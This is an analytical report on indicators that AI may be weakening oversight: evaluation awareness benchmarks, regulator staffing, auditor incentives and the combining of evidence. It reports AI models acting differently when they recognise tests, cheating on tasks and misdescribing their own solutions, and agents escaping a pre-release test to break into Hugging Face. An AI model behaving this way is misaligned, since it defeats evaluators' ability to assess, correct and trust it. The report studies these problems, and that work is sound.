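Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two tests, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to three real conversations. The test has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a test and a real conversation, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

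Unlike the share of tests that a model recognises, AUROC does not give a high score to a model that calls everything a test. Such a model recognises 100% of tests, but its AUROC is 0.5. Asking about tests may also make a model rate every transcript as more likely to be a test. If that adds 0.1 to all five scores in the example, the AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores does not change.

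### EvalDetectBench

EvalDetectBench, which came out in September 2026, measures how well models can recognise tests when asked. Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. For each of 12 models, they chose the combination of up to five questions, from a list of 20, that best brought out the model's ability. They scored each transcript by the share of those questions on which the model identified it as a test.

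The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. Google's scores rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87, OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83, and Anthropic's from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's increase may reflect model size as well as age, because Haiku is its small, cheap line and Opus its large one.

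Seemingly minor testing choices can produce differences as large as these. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than the whole improvement in OpenAI's family. Scores also depend on which model took part in the real conversations. Every model judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, and the identity of the model in the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. A developer that tested its old and new models on different transcripts could find a change unrelated to their ability to recognise tests.

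Some models may recognise only the format of a test, such as a multiple-choice question. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 openly available models, the best of which reached an AUROC of 0.714 at recognising tests. When the format of the prompts no longer gave away their purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and one model's fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is fairly good news for evaluators, because a format is easy to change. But these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may notice subtler clues.

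### Why the published rates do not form a trend

The clearest increases in reasoning about tests come from following a single model through its training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied an OpenAI training run in which the rate of such reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the tests stay the same throughout, changes in the tests can't explain such a rise, but it could still partly result from the model writing longer reasoning and so mentioning more of everything.

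The latest rates for finished models come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The rate was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript of an automated safety audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score at least 6, not the share in which the model says it is being tested. A score of 6 or higher requires internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. A transcript would score lower if the model recognised the test but acted no differently, so the figure could understate how often the model recognises tests.

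Other studies count quite different things.

| Models | What the study counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models (Heidari and colleagues) | Outputs with any sign of awareness, even ambiguous | 0.2% to 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (AISI) | Interactions that mention a test | 2.3% |
| OpenAI training run | Reasoning about tests, early and late in training | 2% and 20.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Transcripts where internal signs link awareness to a choice | 43% |

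AISI's figure for early 2026 and Anthropic's for November can't be compared, because AISI counted remarks and Anthropic counted internal signs, in different tests. The almost 19-fold difference between them therefore doesn't show that recognition rose that much in a year. Even when the method stays the same, the direction can vary. Stated awareness fell from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, while Anthropic reports that it was significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

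A test's result can depend as much on its design as on the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found stated awareness below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. For two of the other four, it differed by almost nine percentage points depending on whether a hint about the user's preferences came from the user or from a tool.

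Measuring a real trend would require running old and new models on the same transcripts, with the same method and judge. The transcripts would also have to stay private, because a model that had seen them in training might recognise those particular tests without being better at recognising tests in general. But developers have a reason to keep replacing their tests. OpenAI says a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). If OpenAI responds by building more realistic tests, its published rates could stay flat while its models' ability to recognise tests keeps growing.

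### An outside evaluator withholds its assessment

At least once, a model's recognition that it was being tested has stopped an outside evaluator from reaching a conclusion. In late January 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo Research two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's output often included statements that it was in a test. Apollo decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and stated in Anthropic's system card that its work should not count as evidence either way.

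This is direct evidence of lost capacity, because Apollo had the staff and the access but its tests no longer supported a conclusion. A shortage of time also contributed. Anthropic released the model in February, and with several more months Apollo might have designed tests that worked.

AISI tested the same model for three working days and published a result. It found no sabotage of safety research, but warned that the model might behave differently outside a test. Its figure for stated awareness was 2.3%, while Apollo saw high levels, probably because they used different tests. Whether an evaluator withholds a result or publishes it with a warning depends partly on its standards, so a rise in the number of withheld assessments could mean that evaluators had become more careful.

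### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Apollo's caution was justified only if recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Several findings from 2026 suggest that the effect is often small.

The most direct test is to edit a model's reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that when Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed statements about being in a test, the answers of openly available models changed only slightly, if at all. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five models' compliance with requests changed by more than 1% when they had reason to think the situation was not a test of their training.

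Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests in different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those that said a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% of those that said the situation was real. They may therefore have become more careful because both framings raised the stakes, whether or not they thought they were being tested.

They also compared measures of how well models recognise tests, how they behave, and how easily researchers could alter either. Only one of the 15 correlations between these measures was statistically significant, and they conclude that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. But that correlation was strong and linked how well a model recognises tests with how much the framing of a harmful request affects it, so the two abilities are related to some extent.

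Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real programming work. The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

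The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test may explain this. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would make ignoring the warning seem right. However, the models may have guessed correctly more often on easier attempts, so the guess may not account for the whole difference. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that the test matches real cases only approximately.

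Other evidence supports the common worry that models look safer than they are when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' unprompted remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of a test changed its willingness to comply with harmful requests. When Anthropic used this method to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in tests where it had the opportunity.

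These results don't necessarily contradict those of Knecht and colleagues. Deleting the words "this is a test" from a model's reasoning may not remove its recognition that it is being tested, and Heidari and colleagues found that models' internal signals of recognition were barely related to their statements. The evidence that stated awareness has little effect is therefore fairly good for the models tested, but it is much less informative about unstated awareness.

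It may also go out of date quickly. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark measuring their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%, but the rate for its successor, Fable 5.2, fell from 34% to 7%.

The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. It also shows how a model responds when told it is being tested, not whether it would recognise a test on its own. But it fits METR's warning about models that misbehave less. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next most honest model. At first peralice mistook some of these cases for grading errors because the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

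Test recognition doesn't distort every measurement. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small models on harmful advice and measured how their behaviour changed. The change was just as large on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others. Kaplan still considers evaluation awareness the blind spot of any test that relies on behaviour.

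### What would show lost capacity

The rates at which AI models cheat on tests or recognise them already count as evidence that alignment is hard. Evidence that oversight institutions have lost capacity therefore has to come from what evaluators can conclude and how much work it takes them.

Models that recognise tests may be a bigger problem for outside evaluators than for developers. OpenAI could compare its models' test results with real programming sessions because it holds the records, and Anthropic can look inside its models. Outside evaluators usually can't do either. METR says an ordinary test before release can't show whether models are just getting better at avoiding detection, because checking this requires deep access to a company's internal systems. If models keep getting better at recognising tests, developers could retain much of their ability to test their own models, while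 outsiders would depend more on what developers tell them.

The most visible sign would be an increase in assessments that evaluators start but cannot conclude. Apollo's decision is a single case, and calculating a rate would require evaluators to report every assessment they begin and why they abandoned any. The count should separate assessments abandoned for lack of time from those abandoned because the model recognised the tests.

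Wider error ranges would be another sign, but they can have causes other than cheating. If a model completes nearly every task, its time horizon is uncertain because too few hard tasks are left to find its limit. The ratio between the highest and lowest estimates under the three scoring rules is more specific to cheating. It is 1 for a model that never cheats, because all three rules give the same answer, and at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If METR kept records of cheating by the earlier models it tested, it could calculate this ratio for them and show whether cheating is making its measurements less certain over time.

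Evaluators could also record how many hours they spend per usable result:

hours per usable result = hours per assessment / share of assessments that reach a conclusion.

Suppose an evaluator has 2,400 hours a year for assessments. If each assessment takes 200 hours and always reaches a conclusion, the evaluator produces 12 results. If checking for cheating and building more realistic tests raise the time to 300 hours, and a quarter of assessments still reach no conclusion, each usable result takes 400 hours and the evaluator produces six. Its capacity has halved with the same staff, although a larger staff could make up the difference.

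Assessments can also take more hours because newer models can do more and need longer tests. Evaluators could separate the two causes by logging the time they spend reading transcripts for signs of cheating and redesigning tests that models recognise. They could also repeat part of an assessment on an older model each year. If the old model still takes 200 hours and the new one takes 300, the extra time is due to the new model, not slower evaluators.

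## Regulator staffing compared with the companies regulated

Even with tests that models can't game, a government needs people to run the tests, interpret the results and act on them. The three most important public bodies here are the European Commission's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took a new name in autumn 2026. Their staff numbers and budgets are easy to compare with those of AI developers, but the comparison is evidence of AI's effect on these bodies only if we know why the numbers changed.

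### Which of the three can enforce anything

Only the AI Office can compel an AI developer to act. It has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, adds that the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

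The office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

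More staff would not fix every weakness in these powers. The Act generally exempts tests that a developer runs before releasing a model. It was therefore unclear how far the Act applied when OpenAI's agents escaped from such a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

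The US and UK bodies evaluate AI but do not regulate it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page of the renamed US centre, describes voluntary agreements with developers and mentions no enforcement role. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the AI companies nor the rest of the federal government is legally required to listen to the centre. The UK's AISI has no regulatory powers either, though it appears to have more influence within its own government.

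### Headcounts and budgets

Eunews (2024) reported a plan for 140 staff at the AI Office's launch. A year after the office opened in June 2024, it had just over 100, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. By September 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Those hires would have brought the total to at least 160. In July 2026 a Commission official put the total at 145, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

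The office missed its own target but still grew by up to 16% in about ten months. Of its 145 staff, 38 were in the AI safety unit, which deals with the most capable models, and 34 were in the regulation and compliance unit.

Other counts of the safety unit differ slightly. Stan gives 36 and tportal 37, while the EU's technology commissioner told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 40 (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A difference of four people is about a tenth of the unit, so comparing figures from different sources across years could show a change that never happened.

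Announcements of new posts are an even less reliable measure. In November 2025, MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 people. In July 2026, the Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* described the office as expanding by 38, but Soares explains that those posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Nair, on the news site Forkast, reports about 40 contract posts with a deadline in September 2026. Together with the 35 planned in 2025, these come to 166 new posts, more than the office's entire staff, but some of the plans probably overlap.

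In the United States, CAISI received $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings its yearly total to about $15 million. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027.

The UK institute (AISI) employed about 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Transformer reported in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. If AISI's staff had not changed in the meantime, CAISI had fewer than about 83 people. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the UK's. The two funding ratios are compatible, and differ mainly in whether the US figure includes a loan. With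 the loan, the US figure is $15 million, and six times that is $90 million. Without it, the figure is $10 million, and eight times that is $80 million.

| Body | Staff | Yearly funding | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 (July 2026) | €46.5 million initially | Can demand information and access, order changes and impose fines |
| US centre | Fewer than about 83 (estimate) | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | None |
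| UK AISI | About 250 (August 2025) | $80–90 million (estimate) | None |

Estimates of how many people would be enough are matters of opinion, and most come from people who want the agencies to grow. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites an estimate that the EU needs more than 150 people to supervise the strongest models. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks asked for 160 by 2030. European Business Review published a call for more than 200 across the safety and compliance units, which together had 72 in July.

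IFP, a think tank, calculated that the US centre would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the government's AI plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre at $67–155 million. IFP assumes each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees, with nothing left for computing.

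Headcount also doesn't measure how experienced the staff are or what they are free to do. The EU's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal, and the official who took over in January 2026 had a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. Output is more informative than headcount. Transformer notes that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The difference might reflect how much access each body had as well as how good its staff were.

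### What to divide by

Figures for the companies are harder to find. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are private, they have not had to publish regular headcounts, and Google's parent company reports its total headcount but not Google DeepMind's. Press estimates in early 2026 put each of the three in the thousands. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for stock market listings in October 2026, which should eventually produce official numbers. None of the three regularly reports how many people work on safety.

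The table below compares the EU safety unit's 38 people with four possible denominators. Most of the inputs are assumed round numbers, chosen to show how much the ratio depends on the denominator. The four incidents are real. Associated Press reported in July that Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations and OpenAI's had hacked one. The last column assumes that the regulator's staff grows by 16% in a year.

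| Denominator | Number | What 38 officials amount to | Assumed growth in a year | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of the three companies | 10,000 | One official per 263 employees | 100% | Down 42% |
| Their safety staff | 500 | One official per 13 safety staff | 50% | Down 23% |
| Major models released each year | 20 | 1.9 officials per model | None | Up 16% |
| Incidents to investigate | 4 | 9.5 officials per incident | 300% | Down 71% |

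The same regulator has become either much weaker or somewhat stronger, depending on the row.

Comparing a regulator's staff with a company's total staff gives the most striking ratio, but probably the least useful one. A developer that hires 1,000 salespeople doesn't need much more oversight. If a developer replaced half its researchers with AI agents, the number of officials per employee would rise, even though the developer would almost certainly be harder to oversee. Anthropic's most-used internal platform runs about 30,000 agents at a time, and a count of employees includes none of them.

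Company safety staff are also a poor denominator, because they do part of the regulator's work by finding problems early and writing the documents that officials read. If a company doubles its safety team, the ratio of regulator staff to safety staff gets worse even though the public is safer.

The number of models better reflects an evaluator's workload, but a new model may need far more testing than the last. The number of incidents would be the best guide to an investigator's workload, but no one knows what it is. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents they had had. A regulator with too few staff may also discover fewer incidents, which would make its ratio of staff to incidents look better.

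The numerator can be manipulated in the same way. The AI Office has six units, some of which exist to promote AI in Europe. Counting all 145 staff instead of the 38 in the safety unit makes the office look almost four times as well staffed.

Measuring the work the regulator does would avoid most of these problems. An open letter summarised in Uuk's newsletter complains that the AI Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The AI Office could publish how many claims it receives about evaluations, computing power and security, and what share it has checked independently. If that share fell year after year, the office would be falling behind, regardless of how staffing had changed at the office or the companies.

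### Politics, hiring rules and pay

Most of the US centre's troubles in 2026 were political. The White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, this was after officials realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, which prompted a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The centre's website still lists a 16 June assessment of a Chinese model. By November, according to ABC News, the centre had no permanent director, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

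The government could have made all of these decisions even if AI tools had weakened no one. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) attributes the weakening to the government itself. Another government could have made the opposite choices with the same technology. The White House science adviser told Congress in July that the centre could use more resources.

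Hiring rules explain much of the delay in Brussels. The Commission employs only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Recruitment takes several months, and Transformer reports that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. By contrast, AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, pays above normal civil service rates and started with more than twice as much money.

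The UK institute is a useful comparison because both bodies compete with the same AI companies for the same kind of people, yet the UK, a single country, has built the larger team. Competition from AI companies can't explain the difference in team size, though it could still be making hiring harder for both.

The pay gap is large. Recent AI Office jobs offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed lightly. For the US centre, IFP budgets for a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn over $1 million in total pay, at least five times that salary.

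The remaining cause is growth in the companies. The AI Office's own staff increased, so only company growth can explain a falling ratio there. Whether this counts as institutional failure depends on the earlier dispute about rising demand. The office didn't lose capacity, but the EU has not yet approved the 38 posts that the Commission says it needs.

### Channels that AI itself drives

AI's commercial success probably weakens regulators mainly through the job market. Companies with fast-growing revenue bid up salaries for a small group of experts, and public pay scales can't match them. Sometimes the companies hire officials directly. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

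People also move from the companies to the regulators. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, the EU's safety unit recruited Simon Möller from Google, and the US centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. These few well-known examples are not enough to tell which flow is larger, and none of the three bodies appears to publish where its departing staff go, though they could easily do so.

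A fair test of whether AI companies are drawing staff away from regulators would compare technical posts with legal ones in the same agency, because hiring rules, political upheaval and budget freezes affect both. If AI companies are the cause, vacancies and departures should have risen faster among technical staff since about 2022. Even then, the cause would be a boom in the industry, not anything special about AI. Financial regulators lose staff to banks for much the same reason.

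AI can also add to an agency's work. This is hard to prove, even in the case of the South Coast comment campaign, where 20,000 letters are on file. The AI Office faces a similar risk, because a company can use AI to answer an information request with thousands of pages. There is no public evidence that any company has done this.

A cyberattack on the European Commission is a more direct example. Báo Quảng Ninh's *EU xác nhận bị tấn công mạng bằng trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026) reports that the Commission discovered the attack, which used AI tools, on 22 October and took several of its applications offline in response. Some were still down on 19 November. Politico reported that the attack had affected translation tools, expense claims and payroll databases, but the Commission would not confirm this. Officials lose time when they can't use their translation software. But nobody has said that the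 attack affected the AI Office in particular, and hackers disrupted governments long before they had AI.

### Agencies' own use of AI

AI could also let a small agency do the work of a larger one. The UK government has built a tool called Consult that sorts responses to public consultations by theme. In 2025 it tried the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, which had more than 2,000 responses, and reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did. The government estimated that Consult could save 75,000 days of analysis a year across about 500 consultations, or about 150 days each.

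That estimate is a projection by the government that built the tool. Sorting by theme also works better for some consultations than for others. If 1,900 people say a treatment is dangerous and one points out an error in the safety data, a list of themes will represent the majority well but may obscure the comment about the error. The agency's output per person would still seem to have risen, because it processed the same number of responses in fewer hours, even if it missed the only comment that should have changed the rule.

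ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, and that a presenter had told staff Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing.

If AI did most of a department's drafting, the department's output would rise by a much smaller proportion. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours of work, of which 200 go into drafting and the rest into evidence gathering, public consultation and legal review. If AI does 90% of the drafting, it saves 180 hours, and the rule takes 820. Each official can then produce about 22% more rules. If checking the AI's draft takes an extra 100 hours, the gain falls to about 9%. If an undetected mistake leads a court to strike down the rule, the department may have to start again.

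A better comparison than counting drafts would follow rules from drafting through any lawsuits, recording total staff hours and how many of the rules survived legal challenge. It would take years because it would have to wait for the lawsuits to finish.

Outside advisers to the European Commission argued in October 2026 that efficiency gains from AI depend on changes in how the administration works. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026) reports that they recommended appointing AI officers by mid-2027 and running trials in two or three departments by the end of that year. The Commission could learn whether AI raises output if it measures those departments' work before the trials start and compares them with similar departments. However, the trial departments would be volunteers, and departments that volunteer may be better than others at adopting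 new tools.

### The Boeing 737 MAX as a comparison without AI

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also part of the US Department of Transportation, is the best-documented case of a regulator coming to rely on the company it oversaw. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

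The FAA had certified the aircraft, but Boeing's employees did much of the checking. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to confirm on its behalf that a design meets the rules. Boeing paid these employees and, under a system it had used since 2009, also chose and managed them.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA office supervising Boeing's certification work had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees. That is one official for every 33 people, or one engineer for every 62. Measured against Boeing's total workforce of more than 150,000, the ratio was about one official for every 3,300 people, so it depends heavily on which Boeing employees are counted. The panel recommended a review of whether the office had enough experienced specialists, so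 that a shortage would not determine which checks the FAA kept for itself.

But the panel thought delegation could be safe if the FAA was sufficiently involved. More seriously, it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and some of the relevant FAA staff did not know about the change.

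In its September 2020 report, the House of Representatives' transportation committee put more weight on incentives. It found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in disputes with the company. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees authorised to act for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. However, a separate committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation had concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was generally effective.

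The case therefore offers AI regulators only a limited lesson about staffing, because another 45 officials would have helped only if some of them had learned how MCAS had changed. The EU's 38 officials similarly depend on what developers tell them. Their legal right to demand documents and access is an advantage, but they have to know what to ask for.

The case also shows that a regulator can lose track of a technical detail without AI being involved. The FAA had too few specialists and relied increasingly on the company it regulated. Finding an AI regulator in the same condition would therefore be little evidence that AI had weakened it. A regulator facing a large company with better engineers would probably end up this way whether or not AI was the cause, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

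### Evaluators whom developers pay or host

Independent evaluators could make up for a shortage of officials, but most of them depend on the companies they evaluate for money, access, computing power or permission to publish.

Anthropic's September 2026 evaluation arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, illustrates the problem. Whatever the terms of the evaluation, Accenture also earns money by helping other companies use Claude. In December 2025, the two firms announced a partnership to do this, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Readers of a favourable report have to allow for this conflict of interest, though it is not evidence that the evaluators would hide anything.

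Evaluators can depend on AI developers without being paid by them. METR took no money for its assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish. AISI is publicly funded, but it has no legal right to access a model if the developer refuses. An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill to be invited back has some reason to be lenient.

The strongest evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system in a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that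 a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. Measuring smoke is also easier to repeat than judging whether a model would behave well outside a test. Still, the same design could work for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, a public body could assign evaluators, and a second team could redo part of each assessment without seeing the first team's conclusions. How often the two teams disagreed would be a useful measure of reliability.

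Proposals in the United States would only partly address the problem. A draft bill described by Transformer would have the federal centre license and oversee organisations that audit AI models. Leading developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The centre would also need enough experts of its own to tell good auditors from lenient ones, but NIST's careers page lists its cyber and chemical and biological teams as not hiring.

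## How the indicators compare as evidence

No indicator yet passes all five tests for the people who oversee AI. The tests are whether an indicator measures capacity or the oversight gap, covers a period of time, changes more where exposure to AI is greater, leaves little room for other causes, and uses different data from the evidence that AI safety is technically hard. The table has two rows for evaluation gaming because how often models game tests is very different evidence from how many assessments evaluators withhold.

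| Indicator | Measures capacity or the gap | Shows change over time | Changes more with AI exposure | Excludes rival causes | Separate from technical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of public comments written by AI | No | No | Not tested | No | Yes |
| Share of AI research led by AI | No | Yes, over six months | Not tested | No | Partly |
| Human review of code | Yes, the gap | Yes, from early 2024 | Unclear | Partly | Yes |
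| Skill at checking without AI | Yes, capacity | Yes, for doctors | Yes, in experiments | Yes, in experiments | Yes |
| Rates of cheating and test recognition | No | Only within one model's training | Not tested | No | No |
| Assessments that evaluators withhold | Yes, capacity | No, only one case | Not tested | No | Partly |
| Regulator staff relative to companies | Partly | Partly | Not tested | No | Yes |

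### What each indicator mainly measures

The share of public comments that AI writes and the share of research that AI leads mostly measure how much people use AI, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. They would be more useful as measures of exposure in a study of something else. The research share also does poorly on the fifth test, because anyone who expects automated research to leave too little time for making AI safe has already counted that share as evidence for the technical premise.

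The level of a staffing ratio depends on politics, hiring rules, pay and the analyst's choice of denominator, among other things. A shortage of staff is fair evidence for the institutional premise that governments are responding inadequately. But, as the Boeing case showed, it is poor evidence that AI is the reason.

A worrying trend may have no clear cause. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses a large number of real conversations with AI assistants for signs that people are giving up their own judgement, for example by treating the AI as an authority. Conversations with the potential for this became more common over time in data from user feedback, but the paper doesn't establish why. AI might have changed, or people might have started using it for more personal decisions. The data also concern individuals, not institutions.

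The fall in reviewers' attention per line of code is the best evidence from ordinary work that the need for checking can grow faster than people's capacity to do it. But reviewers seem to have written about as many comments as before, so the records provide little evidence that AI has made them worse at their jobs.

Tests of unaided skill have the best designs, but their subjects were programmers, students and doctors. Applying the results to regulators and safety researchers means assuming that they learn and forget in roughly the same way. The evidence on withheld assessments comes from a directly relevant organisation, Apollo Research, but it is only one case.

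The rates at which models cheat or recognise tests are the indicators most easily counted as evidence for both premises. Suppose someone gives the technical premise a probability of 40% and the institutional premise 50%, and treats them as independent, so the chance that both are true is 20%. Models then start to cheat more, which is twice as likely if the technical premise is true as if it is false. That raises the technical premise to 57% and the chance of both to 29%. If the same person also doubles the odds of the institutional premise because of the cheating, it rises to 67% and the chance of both to 38%. The extra nine points come from assuming that the two premises are linked, which is what the evidence was supposed to test.

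### Why the likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied

Several weak indicators can add up to strong evidence, but only if each one adds something new. Suppose three indicators each have a likelihood ratio of 2, and the starting probability that AI is reducing oversight capacity is 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. If the indicators are independent, the odds double three times, to 24 to 7, or about 77%. If all three reflect one underlying fact, such as the growing use of AI, the odds double only once, to 6 to 7, or about 46%.

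The general rule is

final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃,

where LR₁ is the likelihood ratio of one observation on its own, LR₂ is the ratio for another observation given that the one before it has already turned up, and LR₃ takes both of the others as given.

| Relationship between the three indicators | Ratios | Combined ratio | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 77% |
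| Partly overlapping | 2, 1.5, 1.2 | 3.6 | 61% |
| All reflect one fact | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 46% |

Multiplying the probabilities of dependent events as if they were independent can do serious harm. In 1999 an English court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons, after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two cot deaths in an affluent family was 1 in 73 million. He had squared his estimate for a single death, about 1 in 8,500. But brothers share genes and a home, so a second cot death may be much more likely after a first. The Royal Statistical Society later said the figure had no statistical basis.

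Independent indicators can still move together. Two good thermometers agree because both respond to the temperature of the room, so their agreement is evidence that the readings are accurate. It is much weaker evidence if both hang above the same radiator, because they would then agree even if the rest of the room was cold.

The general growth of AI use may be a shared cause of changes in the oversight indicators. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a case in which two quantities have a shared cause and are unrelated once that cause is held fixed. Comparing agencies that use AI equally would test for this. If AI-written filings and missed errors rise together only because AI use is growing, they should be unrelated among those agencies.

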